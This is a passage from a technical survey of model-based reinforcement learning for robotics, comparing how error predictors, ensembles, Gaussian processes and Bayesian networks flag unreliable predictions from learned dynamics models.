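Planning for the box was fastest with the fixed-grip model alone, but the plans often failed. The model treated a rod held at one end as if it could not swing, but the real rod pivoted and fell. Plans made with the estimators or the simulator were among the most reliable. The estimators steered the planner towards grasps near the middle of the rod, where the simple model was accurate. Part of the gain in speed came from the search method, as the difference between the two middle rows shows.

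The estimators had to be more precise near the planner's error limit than far from it. For lifting and dropping, the estimate for the drawer model was off by 7.6 cm on average, but it was always high enough for the planner to reject that model. The estimate for the fixed-grip model was off by 1.9 cm on average, which could easily change a decision at a limit of 5 cm.

### Borrowing recent errors

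*Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction errors to weight imagined futures without training an error predictor. The robot starts with a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into movements. For each candidate movement, a learned model predicts image features and joint torques ten steps ahead. A critic network then estimates the movement's value from the recent past and the predicted future.

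The confidence in each future step comes from an error that the model made in the previous window of predictions. Hu and colleagues divide the squared error by the average squared size of the predicted and observed features to get a relative error $\rho$, and set

$$\alpha = \max(0.05,\; e^{-\rho})$$

A relative error of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.61, and a relative error of 2 gives 0.14. The critic multiplies each future step's weight by $\alpha$, then scales all the weights to sum to 1. If one past step and one future step are equally relevant and $\alpha$ is 0.14, the past step gets 88% of the weight and the future step 12%. The relative error has no units, like the ratio in the 2019 gate.

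Basing confidence in the model on its recent errors assumes that those errors will persist. The confidence depends on what the robot has already done, so at any moment it is the same for every movement the robot could make next. If the robot has been sliding a plug gently towards a socket, a hard shove gets the same confidence as another gentle slide, even if the model has no data on shoves.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on four tasks with real robot arms, such as inserting a USB plug, with 50 trials per task. After 100 training episodes, its average success rate was 23.6% higher, in relative terms, than that of a similar agent whose critic did not use a learned model, and 60% higher than the pretrained network's. The critic also separated successful from failed attempts more clearly, with an average gap between their values of 1.23 standard deviations instead of 0.98. The experiments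 did not include a version without the confidence weights, so these gains may come from the weights, the predicted futures or the torque data.

### When the error predictor is wrong

An error predictor is a learned model, so it can fail in the same unfamiliar places as the model it checks. If all the recorded errors are small and come from the middle of the table, the predictor may predict small errors in the corners too. Planning makes this worse, because a planner that searches for acceptable actions will tend to find those whose error the predictor underestimates.

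For example, suppose the limit is 5 cm and ten candidate actions each have a true deviation of 6 cm. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, each action has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 82%. LaGrassa and Kroemer prove a bound on how far their planner's solution can be from the optimal plan, but the proof assumes that the preconditions are correct, and they don't guarantee this for learned preconditions.

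One defence is to make the error predictor report its own uncertainty. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which grows with distance from the data. The planner accepts an action only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a) < d_{\max}$$

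With $\beta=2$ and an accurate $\sigma$ of 1 cm, an action in the example above passes only if its estimated deviation is below 3 cm. The chance that at least one of the ten bad actions passes falls from 82% to about 1.3%. But the planner also rejects more good actions. One with a true deviation of 3.5 cm would pass 31% of the time instead of 93%.

LaGrassa and colleagues reduce this burden by collecting data where the planner needs it. During training, $\beta$ rises from about −2 to 2, so the robot tries uncertain actions at first and becomes cautious later. It also chooses among trajectories predicted to reach the goal, favouring those with low predicted deviation or high uncertainty. In one comparison, an estimator trained on random actions classified transitions accurately, but the planner never found a route to the goal because too little of the data was relevant to the task.

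LaGrassa and colleagues ran a real-world test in which a robot had to pour 15 mL of water into a container beneath a plant, using a model that did not account for the leaves. They report an improvement of about 80% after four real trajectories. They evaluated each round on five pouring problems, so one pour could change a round's success rate by 20 percentage points.

Another reply is that an error predictor has an easier task than the model. As Bhaskara and Wang argue, it needs to learn only how hard a transition is to predict, not what will happen. It may therefore learn sooner from the same data, but it still has no information about places with no data. The density and variance inputs in DEUP address that problem more directly, provided the training errors include some from unfamiliar inputs. To get such errors for the image test, Jain and colleagues repeatedly trained on eight of the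 ten classes and recorded errors on the other two.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) object on more theoretical grounds to a related group of methods, which train a model to output a distribution over possible probabilities. The spread of this distribution is meant to measure uncertainty about the true probability, but they prove that common training methods do not make it a faithful measure. For instance, after seven heads in ten tosses, a model trained with one standard loss will output a distribution with no spread, entirely concentrated on a 0.7 probability of heads. Adding a penalty for certainty makes the spread depend on the size of the penalty. In simulations with ten tosses of a fair coin, raising the penalty weight from 0.00001 to 1 increased the model's uncertainty from zero to 96% of its maximum.

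The proof does not apply to DEUP, which Bengs and colleagues describe as a separate approach. An observer can record a prediction error, but ignorance has no true value to record. An error predictor can therefore be checked against new outcomes, although its estimates are untested until those outcomes arrive.

Even a cautious error predictor will miss a change that its inputs don't record. Suppose the robot has pushed only empty glasses, and someone fills one with water. If the state includes the glass's position but not its weight, the full glass looks the same as an empty one, so neither the density estimate nor the Gaussian process will flag it. LaGrassa and colleagues list such hidden variables as a limitation, since their method treats the effects as noise. A moving average of the observed error would at least start to rise after the first push.

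## How do ensembles detect a wrong prediction?

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately. The agent gives every member the same state and action and compares their predictions. If the members predict clearly different outcomes, most of them must be wrong. This check doesn't require a record of past errors, so the agent can use it even for an action it has never tried. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because the members may all make the same mistake.

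### Why the members disagree

Suppose the robot has recorded two pushes, of strength 1 and strength 2, and a model $f(x)$ predicts both results exactly. Then so does

$$f(x) + c\,(x-1)(x-2)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at both recorded strengths. With $c = 0.4$, the two models differ by only 0.1 cm at strength 1.5, between the recorded pushes, but by 4.8 cm at strength 5. The data leave $c$ open. In a neural network, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples settle such choices, so two networks can fit the same data equally well and extrapolate differently. A recorded push at strength 5 would pull their predictions together there.

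Designers can make the members differ more by giving each one different data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) draw a separate dataset for each network by sampling the recorded transitions with replacement. If each sample is as large as the original dataset, each network misses about 37% of the transitions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found that sampling with replacement made their results worse. They train every network on all the data and rely on random starting weights and shuffling to make the networks differ. Both groups found that five networks were usually enough.

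### Probabilistic ensembles

Each member of a probabilistic ensemble predicts a mean and a variance, and learns both with the learned-variance loss described earlier. The variances are meant to capture noise, while differences between the members reflect parameter uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the combination of learned variance and multiple networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Learning the variance gave better uncertainty estimates than using only the spread among networks that predict single values. Combining several networks helped most on inputs far from the data.

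Chua and colleagues used a probabilistic ensemble for planning. Their agent tests each candidate action sequence on many simulated copies of the current state, and different ensemble members predict what happens to different copies. On HalfCheetah, the agent needed about an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns without a model.

With a probabilistic model, an agent also does not have to reject imagined transitions just because the outcome is noisy, as long as the predicted distribution is accurate. On the uneven part of the table, the model draws the glass's position from a bell curve instead of always predicting no movement, so its imagined transitions can vary about as much as real ones.

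### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has $E$ members, and member $e$ predicts one state variable with mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare several measures that agents compute from these numbers. For one variable, the simplest are:

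- Spread of the means: $\frac{1}{E}\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$
- Largest pairwise difference: $\max_{e,f}|\mu_e-\mu_f|$
- Largest predicted variance: $\max_e\sigma_e^2$
- Total mixture variance: $\frac{1}{E}\sum_e(\sigma_e^2+\mu_e^2)-\bar\mu^2$

The total mixture variance is the variance of an outcome drawn from a randomly chosen ensemble member. It equals the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, so it combines noise and disagreement among the members.

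Other measures compare whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For two bell curves it is

$$D(1\,\|\,2)=\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2^2}-1\right]$$

To compute their one-versus-rest score, Pan and colleagues pick an ensemble member at random and merge the other members' predictions into a single bell curve with the mean and variance of their mixture. The score is the divergence of the chosen member's prediction from that curve.

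*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* compares every pair of members instead. For members $e$ and $f$, it constructs a bell curve between them, with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{ef}^2}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}\right),\qquad \mu_{ef}=\frac{\sigma_{ef}^2}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{\mu_f}{\sigma_f^2}\right)$$

It averages the two members' divergences from this curve, and then averages the results over all pairs.

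The table shows these measures applied to three ensemble members' predictions of where a glass will stop, in centimetres. The robot has plenty of data in the first two columns, but the outcomes are much noisier in one than in the other. It has no data in the third.

| | Familiar, little noise | Familiar, much noise | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 4, 5, 9 |
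| Predicted variances | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Spread of the means | 0.007 | 0.007 | 4.67 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Largest predicted variance | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Total mixture variance | 1.01 | 9.01 | 6.67 |
| One-versus-rest score | at most 0.01 | at most 0.001 | 0.77, 1.21 or 8.62 |
| Average pairwise divergence | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 1.61 |

The largest predicted variance and the total mixture variance are highest in the noisy place, where more data would hardly help. The other measures are highest in the unfamiliar place.

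The one-versus-rest score for this push depends on which member is drawn: it is 8.62 for the member that predicts 9 cm, but only 0.77 for the one that predicts 5 cm. A gate that rejects scores above 2 would therefore accept the push in two draws out of three. Pan and colleagues score the same member that supplies the imagined transition, so the gate would at least reject the outlier's prediction, although that prediction is the only correct one if the glass really stops at 9 cm.

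The pairwise divergence has a different weakness, because large predicted variances can hide disagreement between the means. When two members predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence equals $(\mu_e-\mu_f)^2/(8\sigma^2)$. If all three variances in the unfamiliar place were 100, the average divergence would fall from 1.61 to about 0.02, although the means would still be up to 5 cm apart. This is a practical concern because Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values far from its training data.

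### Scoring an action before trying it

An ensemble can score each action separately, which a regional average error cannot do. If the robot has recorded many slow approaches to the glass and hardly any fast grabs, the members may agree on the outcome of a slow approach and disagree on that of a fast grab, even from the same position. The scores also change as soon as the networks retrain, while an average over a window of past errors still includes old errors until they leave the window.

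*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* illustrates this with a simulated pendulum whose true dynamics are known. The training data came from ten runs of 170 steps, which trace a spiral through the possible angles and speeds. The average pairwise divergence was low along the spiral and rose away from it, much as the true error did. The one-versus-rest score for the same ensemble was noisier, and it was low around the upright position at low speed, where the model was wrong.

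### Keeping the least uncertain share

The ranking gate of Pan and colleagues, described earlier, is part of an agent called masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC). The gate ranks imagined transitions by their one-versus-rest scores.

Pan and colleagues found that M2AC performed about as well as the best model-free method on four simulated robots without added noise, while using roughly a fifth as much real data. On the noisy running task, they found that the one-versus-rest score did better than both the likelihood of the imagined transition under the ensemble and a score that compares a member with the whole ensemble, including itself.

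The three members in the table suggest why it matters to leave the chosen member out of the merged curve. When the curve includes all three, the outlier at 9 cm scores 0.73 and the member at 4 cm scores 0.82. The outlier widens the curve so much that its own prediction no longer stands out. When the curve excludes the outlier, the outlier scores 8.62.

### The certain set

Instead of keeping a fixed share of transitions, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* applies a threshold, in an agent called MACURA. The states and actions with disagreement $u$ below the threshold form the certain set:

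$$\mathcal{E}=\{(s,a): u(s,a)<\kappa\}$$

MACURA starts several hundred rollouts from recorded states. At each step, one of seven networks, chosen at random, supplies the next state, and the agent computes the average pairwise divergence between all seven networks' predictions. If the average is below $\kappa$, the agent stores the transition and continues. Otherwise it discards the transition and ends the rollout. No rollout exceeds ten steps, since errors can build up even inside the certain set.

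The agent adjusts $\kappa$ as it learns. In each round $k$ of rollouts, it finds the value $\hat u_k$ that 95% of the first-step disagreements do not exceed. After $K$ rounds, the threshold is

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k$$

where $\xi$ is a constant chosen for each task. The first steps start from states the robot has visited, so their disagreement shows what is normal on familiar ground. With $\xi=1$, if $\hat u_k$ falls from 10 to 6 to 2 over three rounds, the threshold in the third round is 6, three times the current value. An improving model therefore gets longer rollouts. On the Walker task, MACURA's average rollout did start short and lengthen during training, while M2AC's stayed constant.

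The experiments covered five simulated robots, with five training runs each. MACURA learned considerably faster than M2AC and MBPO on most tasks, especially the more complex ones, and often reached higher final performance than SAC. Part of this advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison only MACURA among the three model-based agents added random noise to its actions in the environment. With the same kind of noise and a carefully tuned rollout schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks. When none of the three used this noise, MACURA still did best on most tasks. The researchers had to write their own version of M2AC and struggled to make it stable, so M2AC may be capable of better results.

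Tests on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, changed one part of MACURA at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranking instead of a threshold | Much lower performance |
| One-versus-rest score instead of pairwise divergence | Good learning at first, then collapse |
| Fixed threshold | Unstable learning |
| Very large $\xi$ | Unstable, as the agent exploits model errors |
| Very small $\xi$ | Also unstable |

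The last result is surprising because a strict gate should let in fewer errors. The researchers suspect that a strict gate leaves the agent with too narrow a range of imagined data, so its value estimates overfit. M2AC improved only slightly when it used the pairwise divergence, which suggests that a reliable score matters more for a threshold than for a ranking.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* presents $\xi$ as easy to tune because a wide range of values works on a given task. But the chosen values run from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper, a hopping robot, so what counts as "certain" differs greatly between tasks. The gate also didn't keep MACURA stable when training on HalfCheetah continued from 400,000 to a million real steps. MBPO became unstable too, probably because both methods' networks overfitted.

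In 2026, Frauenknecht and colleagues restated the certain set and described its use on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot. They also used Infoprop, a method for limiting the errors that build up along a rollout. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot raced substantially better than with a conventional controller that plans ahead.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) restricts real actions using a "certain set", where the model is certain of its predictions. A trained filter changes any action that would lead to a failure or out of this set. As the robot collects data inside the set, the model improves and the set grows. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe-learning methods.

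### The cost of more members

Seven networks take about seven times as much computation to train as one, and seven times as much memory. The members can train in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Each imagined step also needs seven predictions, although the agent uses only one of them as the next state. A refused transition takes as much computation as an accepted one, whereas the gate of Hafez and colleagues refuses a transition before predicting it. The extra computation and memory are modest for MACURA's networks, which have four layers of 200 or 400 units, but much greater for models that predict camera images.

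Larger ensembles don't always give a better signal. Lu and colleagues found that the best number of members depends on the task, the data and the measure. They studied offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and can't collect more, and an automated search chose ensembles of 6 to 13 models.

Adding members also changes the scale of some measures. If the predicted means are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the largest pairwise difference averages 2.3 with five members and 3.1 with ten. With ten members, more transitions would therefore exceed a threshold chosen for five, even if the predictions were no worse. The total mixture variance changes less.

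A single model may sometimes be enough. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) uses a model that predicts the parts of the next state in sequence, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. With the model's own variance as the uncertainty signal, this method got better results than ensembles on a standard set of offline tasks. Those tasks are deterministic, though, so the method did not have to separate noise from model error.

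### When all members make the same mistake

Let the true outcome be $\mu$, and write each member's prediction as

$$\mu_e=\mu+b+\delta_e$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $\delta_e$ is the member's own deviation. The differences between members contain only the $\delta_e$, since $b$ cancels. If $b$ is 3 cm and the individual deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the members look nearly unanimous while all of them are about 3 cm off.

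Model inadequacy can make every network in an ensemble wrong in the same place, as when ten networks all failed to follow a steep curve. If the networks are too small, the set of inputs where the ensemble is treated as certain could therefore include some where every prediction is wrong.

Shared layers can also make ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction. To save computation, many agents that learn from images train one encoder and add several small networks that predict the next encoded state. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same code as a familiar one, the small networks all receive a familiar input and agree. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks are known to map very different inputs to similar internal codes, so even separate networks can have this problem.

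In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested five small networks on top of one shared model of this kind. They ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated control tasks, then repeated the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error. The error grew along the rollouts, but the networks' disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, while in rollouts from unfamiliar states it started high and soon fell to the same low level.

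Berger and colleagues attribute this to the shared model, which tends to pull rollouts back towards situations common in the training data. Suppose the robot's hand misses the glass, but the model's next few predicted states drift towards a typical successful grasp. The ensemble members were trained on many successful grasps, so their predictions agree even though the real hand is empty. The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave, perhaps because the situations a trained agent encounters most are often those where it succeeds.

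Disagreement may have fallen in rollouts from unfamiliar states partly because the researchers chose those starting points for their high disagreement. This selection effect can't explain why the error grew undetected in rollouts from familiar states. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates won't be enough and that the shared model has to change. The model predicted rewards accurately when it received a real image before each prediction.

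## What do Bayesian models say about their own errors?

An ensemble compares a handful of models. A Bayesian model considers every possible setting of its parameters and gives each one a probability. Its designers choose a prior, the distribution over settings before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution given the data:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)$$

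Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $D$ for the recorded transitions. Suppose $\theta$ has two possible settings that are equally probable at first, and the recorded outcomes are four times as probable under the first as under the second. Their posterior probabilities are then 80% and 20%.

The agent predicts by averaging over the posterior, and the variance of the predicted outcome $Y$ at an input $x$ has two parts:

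$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\theta])$$

The first part is the noise. The second is the posterior variance, which measures how much the predicted means differ between plausible settings.

### Doubt can shrink while the error stays

Let $\theta$ be the average distance, in centimetres, that one particular push moves the glass. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model assumes that each outcome has a noise variance of 1. After $n$ pushes with outcomes $y_i$, the posterior is again a bell curve:

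$$\text{mean}=\frac{\sum y_i}{1+n},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The posterior variance is 0.1 after 9 pushes and 0.01 after 99, so adding the assumed noise variance of 1 gives a predictive variance of 1.1 and then 1.01. Neither variance depends on the outcomes of the pushes. For example, nine outcomes of 1.11 cm add up to about 10 cm, and so do five of +10 cm and four of −10 cm. Both datasets therefore give a posterior mean of about 1 and a posterior variance of 0.1, even though the mean squared distance of the outcomes from that mean is about 0.01 in the first and 99 in the second. The calculation is correct under the assumed noise, but the spread of outcomes in the second dataset makes that assumption very implausible.

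The same holds for every linear model with known noise. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the posterior covariance as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ the prior variance. Now fit a straight line to $y=x^2$ again, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. Give the intercept and the slope a prior variance of 1 each, and let the model assume a noise variance of 1. The table shows the posterior variance of the line's height and its actual squared error, both averaged over $x$.

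| Observations | Posterior variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.020 | 0.089 |
| 9,999 | 0.0002 | 0.089 |

After 9,999 observations, the error, which a running average would still show, is more than 400 times the posterior variance.

### Gaussian processes in PILCO

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. Its kernel $k$ specifies how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other, usually less as the distance between them grows. With observed inputs $X$, the posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

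$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\left(K+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the kernel has a length scale of 5 cm, and the robot has made one noise-free observation. The posterior variance is 0 at that point, 0.63 at 5 cm away and 0.98 at 10 cm. The outcomes affect it only indirectly, when the agent fits the length scale and the noise level to the data.

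*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, an agent that uses this model. PILCO records a few random movements, fits the Gaussian process, and predicts a distribution of states for each future step. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, tries the policy out, and refits the model. When the model is uncertain about where a policy leads, the predicted states spread out, and PILCO averages the cost over all of them rather than deciding whether to trust the model.

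PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a physical cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. In a simulated version of the task, it succeeded 94.52% of the time, but the success rate was 0% when Deisenroth and colleagues kept the model's mean prediction and discarded its posterior variance. Random movements rarely bring the pole near the top, so the model has to extrapolate there, and without the variance the agent treated arbitrary predictions as certain.

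PILCO suits small problems because the computation for each predicted step grows with the square of the number of data points. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to a sparse approximation after 300 points. *From Pixels to Torques* (2015) reports that ten trials with 1,000 data points took about ten hours, even with only two state variables. PILCO also failed consistently in that study when its states came from compressed camera images, as the grasping robot's do.

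PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step. Suppose the only uncertainty is about a constant drift of the hand, whose size per step has a variance of 1. Over ten steps, the total drift has a variance of 100, but treating the drift as independent at each step gives only 10. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can understate the uncertainty, although another of their approximations tends to overstate it.

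### Dropout in Deep PILCO

*Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen) replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a neural network. Computing the exact posterior over a network's weights is infeasible, so the paper used dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) had shown how to interpret dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on during prediction, each random choice of units acts as one model drawn from an approximate posterior.

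Deep PILCO reached a cost of 0.3 on the cart-pole task, compared with 0.4 for PILCO, but needed slightly more trials. Its first 40 trials took 5.85 hours on a graphics processor, while PILCO's took 20.7 hours on an ordinary processor, so the hardware accounts for part of the difference in time. Deep PILCO's running time per trial also stays constant as data accumulate, partly because the network trains only on the last ten trials. Gal and colleagues found that a network of fixed size had trouble fitting new trials along with many old ones.

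Each simulated rollout uses the same choice of units throughout, which should preserve a constant drift. But after every step, the agent replaces the simulated states with new draws from a single bell curve. This breaks the link between a state and the model that produced it, so in the drift example the variance after ten steps is again 10. When Gal and colleagues removed the redraw, the policy held the pole up for half a second and then lost control.

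The designers also have to choose the dropout rate, or how often to switch units off. Rates of 5% and 10% worked best. The model failed to capture the motion with no dropout, even after 75 trials, and it also failed at 20%.

Osband and colleagues object that the dropout distribution does not narrow as evidence accumulates. If an agent copies its dataset ten times, an exact posterior narrows because the copies count as new evidence, but the best dropout network for a given rate stays the same. They call this test somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout adjust the rate to the data. The objection still matters for a gate, because a fixed rate can leave the spread wide even where the robot has plenty of data.

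### Are ensembles Bayesian?

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an ensemble of networks as a practical approximation to the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Osband and colleagues take a position between these two, noting that resampling the data has good theoretical properties as an approximate posterior but arguing that it cannot represent uncertainty that does not come from the data.

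In the push example, suppose each ensemble member resamples the recorded outcomes with replacement and predicts their mean. After one push, every resample contains the same outcome, so the ensemble's variance is 0, while the posterior variance is 0.5. After nine identical outcomes, the ensemble's variance is still 0, compared with 0.1 for the posterior. But for the nine outcomes of +10 and −10, the ensemble's variance is about 11 and the posterior's is still 0.1. The ensemble is overconfident with little data, but its variance reflects scatter that the Bayesian model assumes won't occur.

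Osband and colleagues propose randomised priors as a remedy. For the push, each member draws a value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, adds random noise of variance 1 to every outcome to get $\tilde y_i$, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde y_i-\theta)^2+(\tilde\theta-\theta)^2$$

The solution is $(\sum\tilde y_i+\tilde\theta)/(n+1)$. It averages $n+1$ independent random terms of variance 1, so its variance across members is $1/(n+1)$, which equals the posterior variance. In a neural version, each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the sums agree where there are data, and elsewhere they differ because the random networks differ.

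Random priors matter when rewards are rare. If the robot has never grasped the glass, every recorded reward may be zero, and the members of an ordinary ensemble may all predict zero reward for every movement. Members with different random priors can still make different predictions about untried grasps. The method takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble, plus the evaluation of the fixed networks. It matches the posterior exactly only for linear models with normally distributed noise, and Osband and colleagues mainly tested it on value estimates, not on models of the environment.

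### Bayesian last layers

A cheaper approach keeps a single network and applies Bayesian inference only to its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features $\phi$, and the last layer multiplies them by uncertain weights with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train both parts together. For noise variance $\Sigma$, the prediction has

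$$\text{mean}=\bar w^\top\phi,\qquad \text{variance}=\phi^\top S\phi+\Sigma$$

The computation needed for the variance grows with the square of the number of features. With 64 features, as in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), it is negligible compared with the computation in the rest of the network. The method therefore scales to large networks that would take a lot of compute to train five times.

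The drawback is that the model treats its features as certain, so, like an ensemble with a common encoder, it gives a low variance to an unfamiliar input with familiar features. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises last-layer methods for failing to forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse. Harrison and colleagues illustrate uncertainty growing in a gap between data points, but they use a version that also treats the earlier layers as uncertain.

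The comparison with ensembles gave mixed results. The ensemble assigned higher probability to the true outcomes on each of six standard regression datasets, though some of the gaps were small. A last-layer model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles was slightly better than the ensemble at identifying pictures of house numbers as outside the training data, scoring 0.969 against 0.947, where 1 is perfect.

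### Changing what the posterior rewards

In a standard posterior, a setting's weight depends on how probable it makes the data. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, replace this measure with a loss of the designer's choice. They look for the distribution $q$ over last-layer weights $W$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\text{loss}(W)]+\lambda\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

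where $p$ is the prior, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the prior. The standard method is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood of single transitions.

One of their alternatives scores whole rollouts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises a large miss roughly in proportion to its size instead of its square. For a miss of 10 with a predicted standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood has a gradient of 10 with respect to the mean, whereas the CRPS gradient never exceeds 1. The table gives median results on recorded movements of the Mini Wheelbot, the balancing unicycle robot.

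| Training loss | One-step squared error | Error after 100 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, single steps | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 min |
| CRPS, each step from a real state | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 min |
| CRPS, the model's own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 min |

Training the model on its own rollouts made it about eighteen times more accurate at predicting 100 steps ahead, although its one-step error doubled. On 18 simulated systems, the multi-step losses did better than the single-step loss whenever training remained stable. Brunzema and colleagues changed only the loss and kept the network the same, so the improvement came from the loss. They did not compare the model with ensembles or Gaussian processes, or use it to control a robot.

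Lin and colleagues also change the loss, in an offline agent called PSPO. It uses posterior sampling, drawing a model at random from the posterior to generate imagined transitions. PSPO trains ten models on the dataset and gives each model $T$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta F(T))$. The score $F$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's current action values and the targets implied by the model's predictions. With $\beta=1$, two models with scores of 0.2 and 1.2 get relative weights of 73% and 27%.

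PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 standard offline datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Weighting the ten models equally lowered the score on every dataset, by between 1.7% and 68.1%. PSPO took 112 milliseconds per training step, compared with 81 for the runner-up.

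The weights measure agreement with the agent's value estimates, not with recorded next states. If the agent overrates fast grabs, a model that wrongly predicts they will succeed may agree best with its estimates, gain weight and supply more of the imagined data. Lin and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the weights, values and policy settle into a consistent combination, but the model can still be wrong. A penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour limits the damage, though the models' predicted returns still stayed above the actual returns during training.

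### When no available model is right

The most direct Bayesian fix for an inadequate model is to consider a wider range of models. Adding an $x^2$ term to the straight line removes its error completely. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses Bayesian neural networks because, it argues, Gaussian processes and similar models can express only simple kinds of noise, while unmeasured influences, such as gusts of wind on a boat, can affect motion in complex ways. In the Go-Right corridor, a model that could express two separate outcomes would generate each prize lamp as on or off, never at one third brightness, but it still could not predict whether the lamp would be on.

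A model can also learn the noise level. For the straight line, a single learned variance would equal the average squared error, but the squared error is 0 where the line crosses the curve and 0.44 at the ends, which is five times the learned variance. Brunzema and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulated system that circles a loop at varying speed. About 82% of the training states came from the slow part, and large errors in the fast part inflated the noise estimate for the whole loop. The CRPS losses brought the estimate close to the true noise.

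A generalised loss can therefore choose a more useful wrong model, but the result is no longer a posterior in the usual sense, and its variance still doesn't track the model's error. In the push example, keeping the log-likelihood but multiplying the penalty for moving away from the prior by ten gives a variance of $1/(1+n/10)$. After 99 pushes the variance is 0.09 instead of 0.01, whether or not the outcomes agree with the model.

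## Does a small one-step error justify a long imagined sequence?

An average prediction error, an ensemble score and a posterior variance each describe a single prediction step. A rollout uses each prediction as the input to the next, so its error also depends on how the model's predictions change when the input state is already slightly wrong.

### How fast can the error grow?

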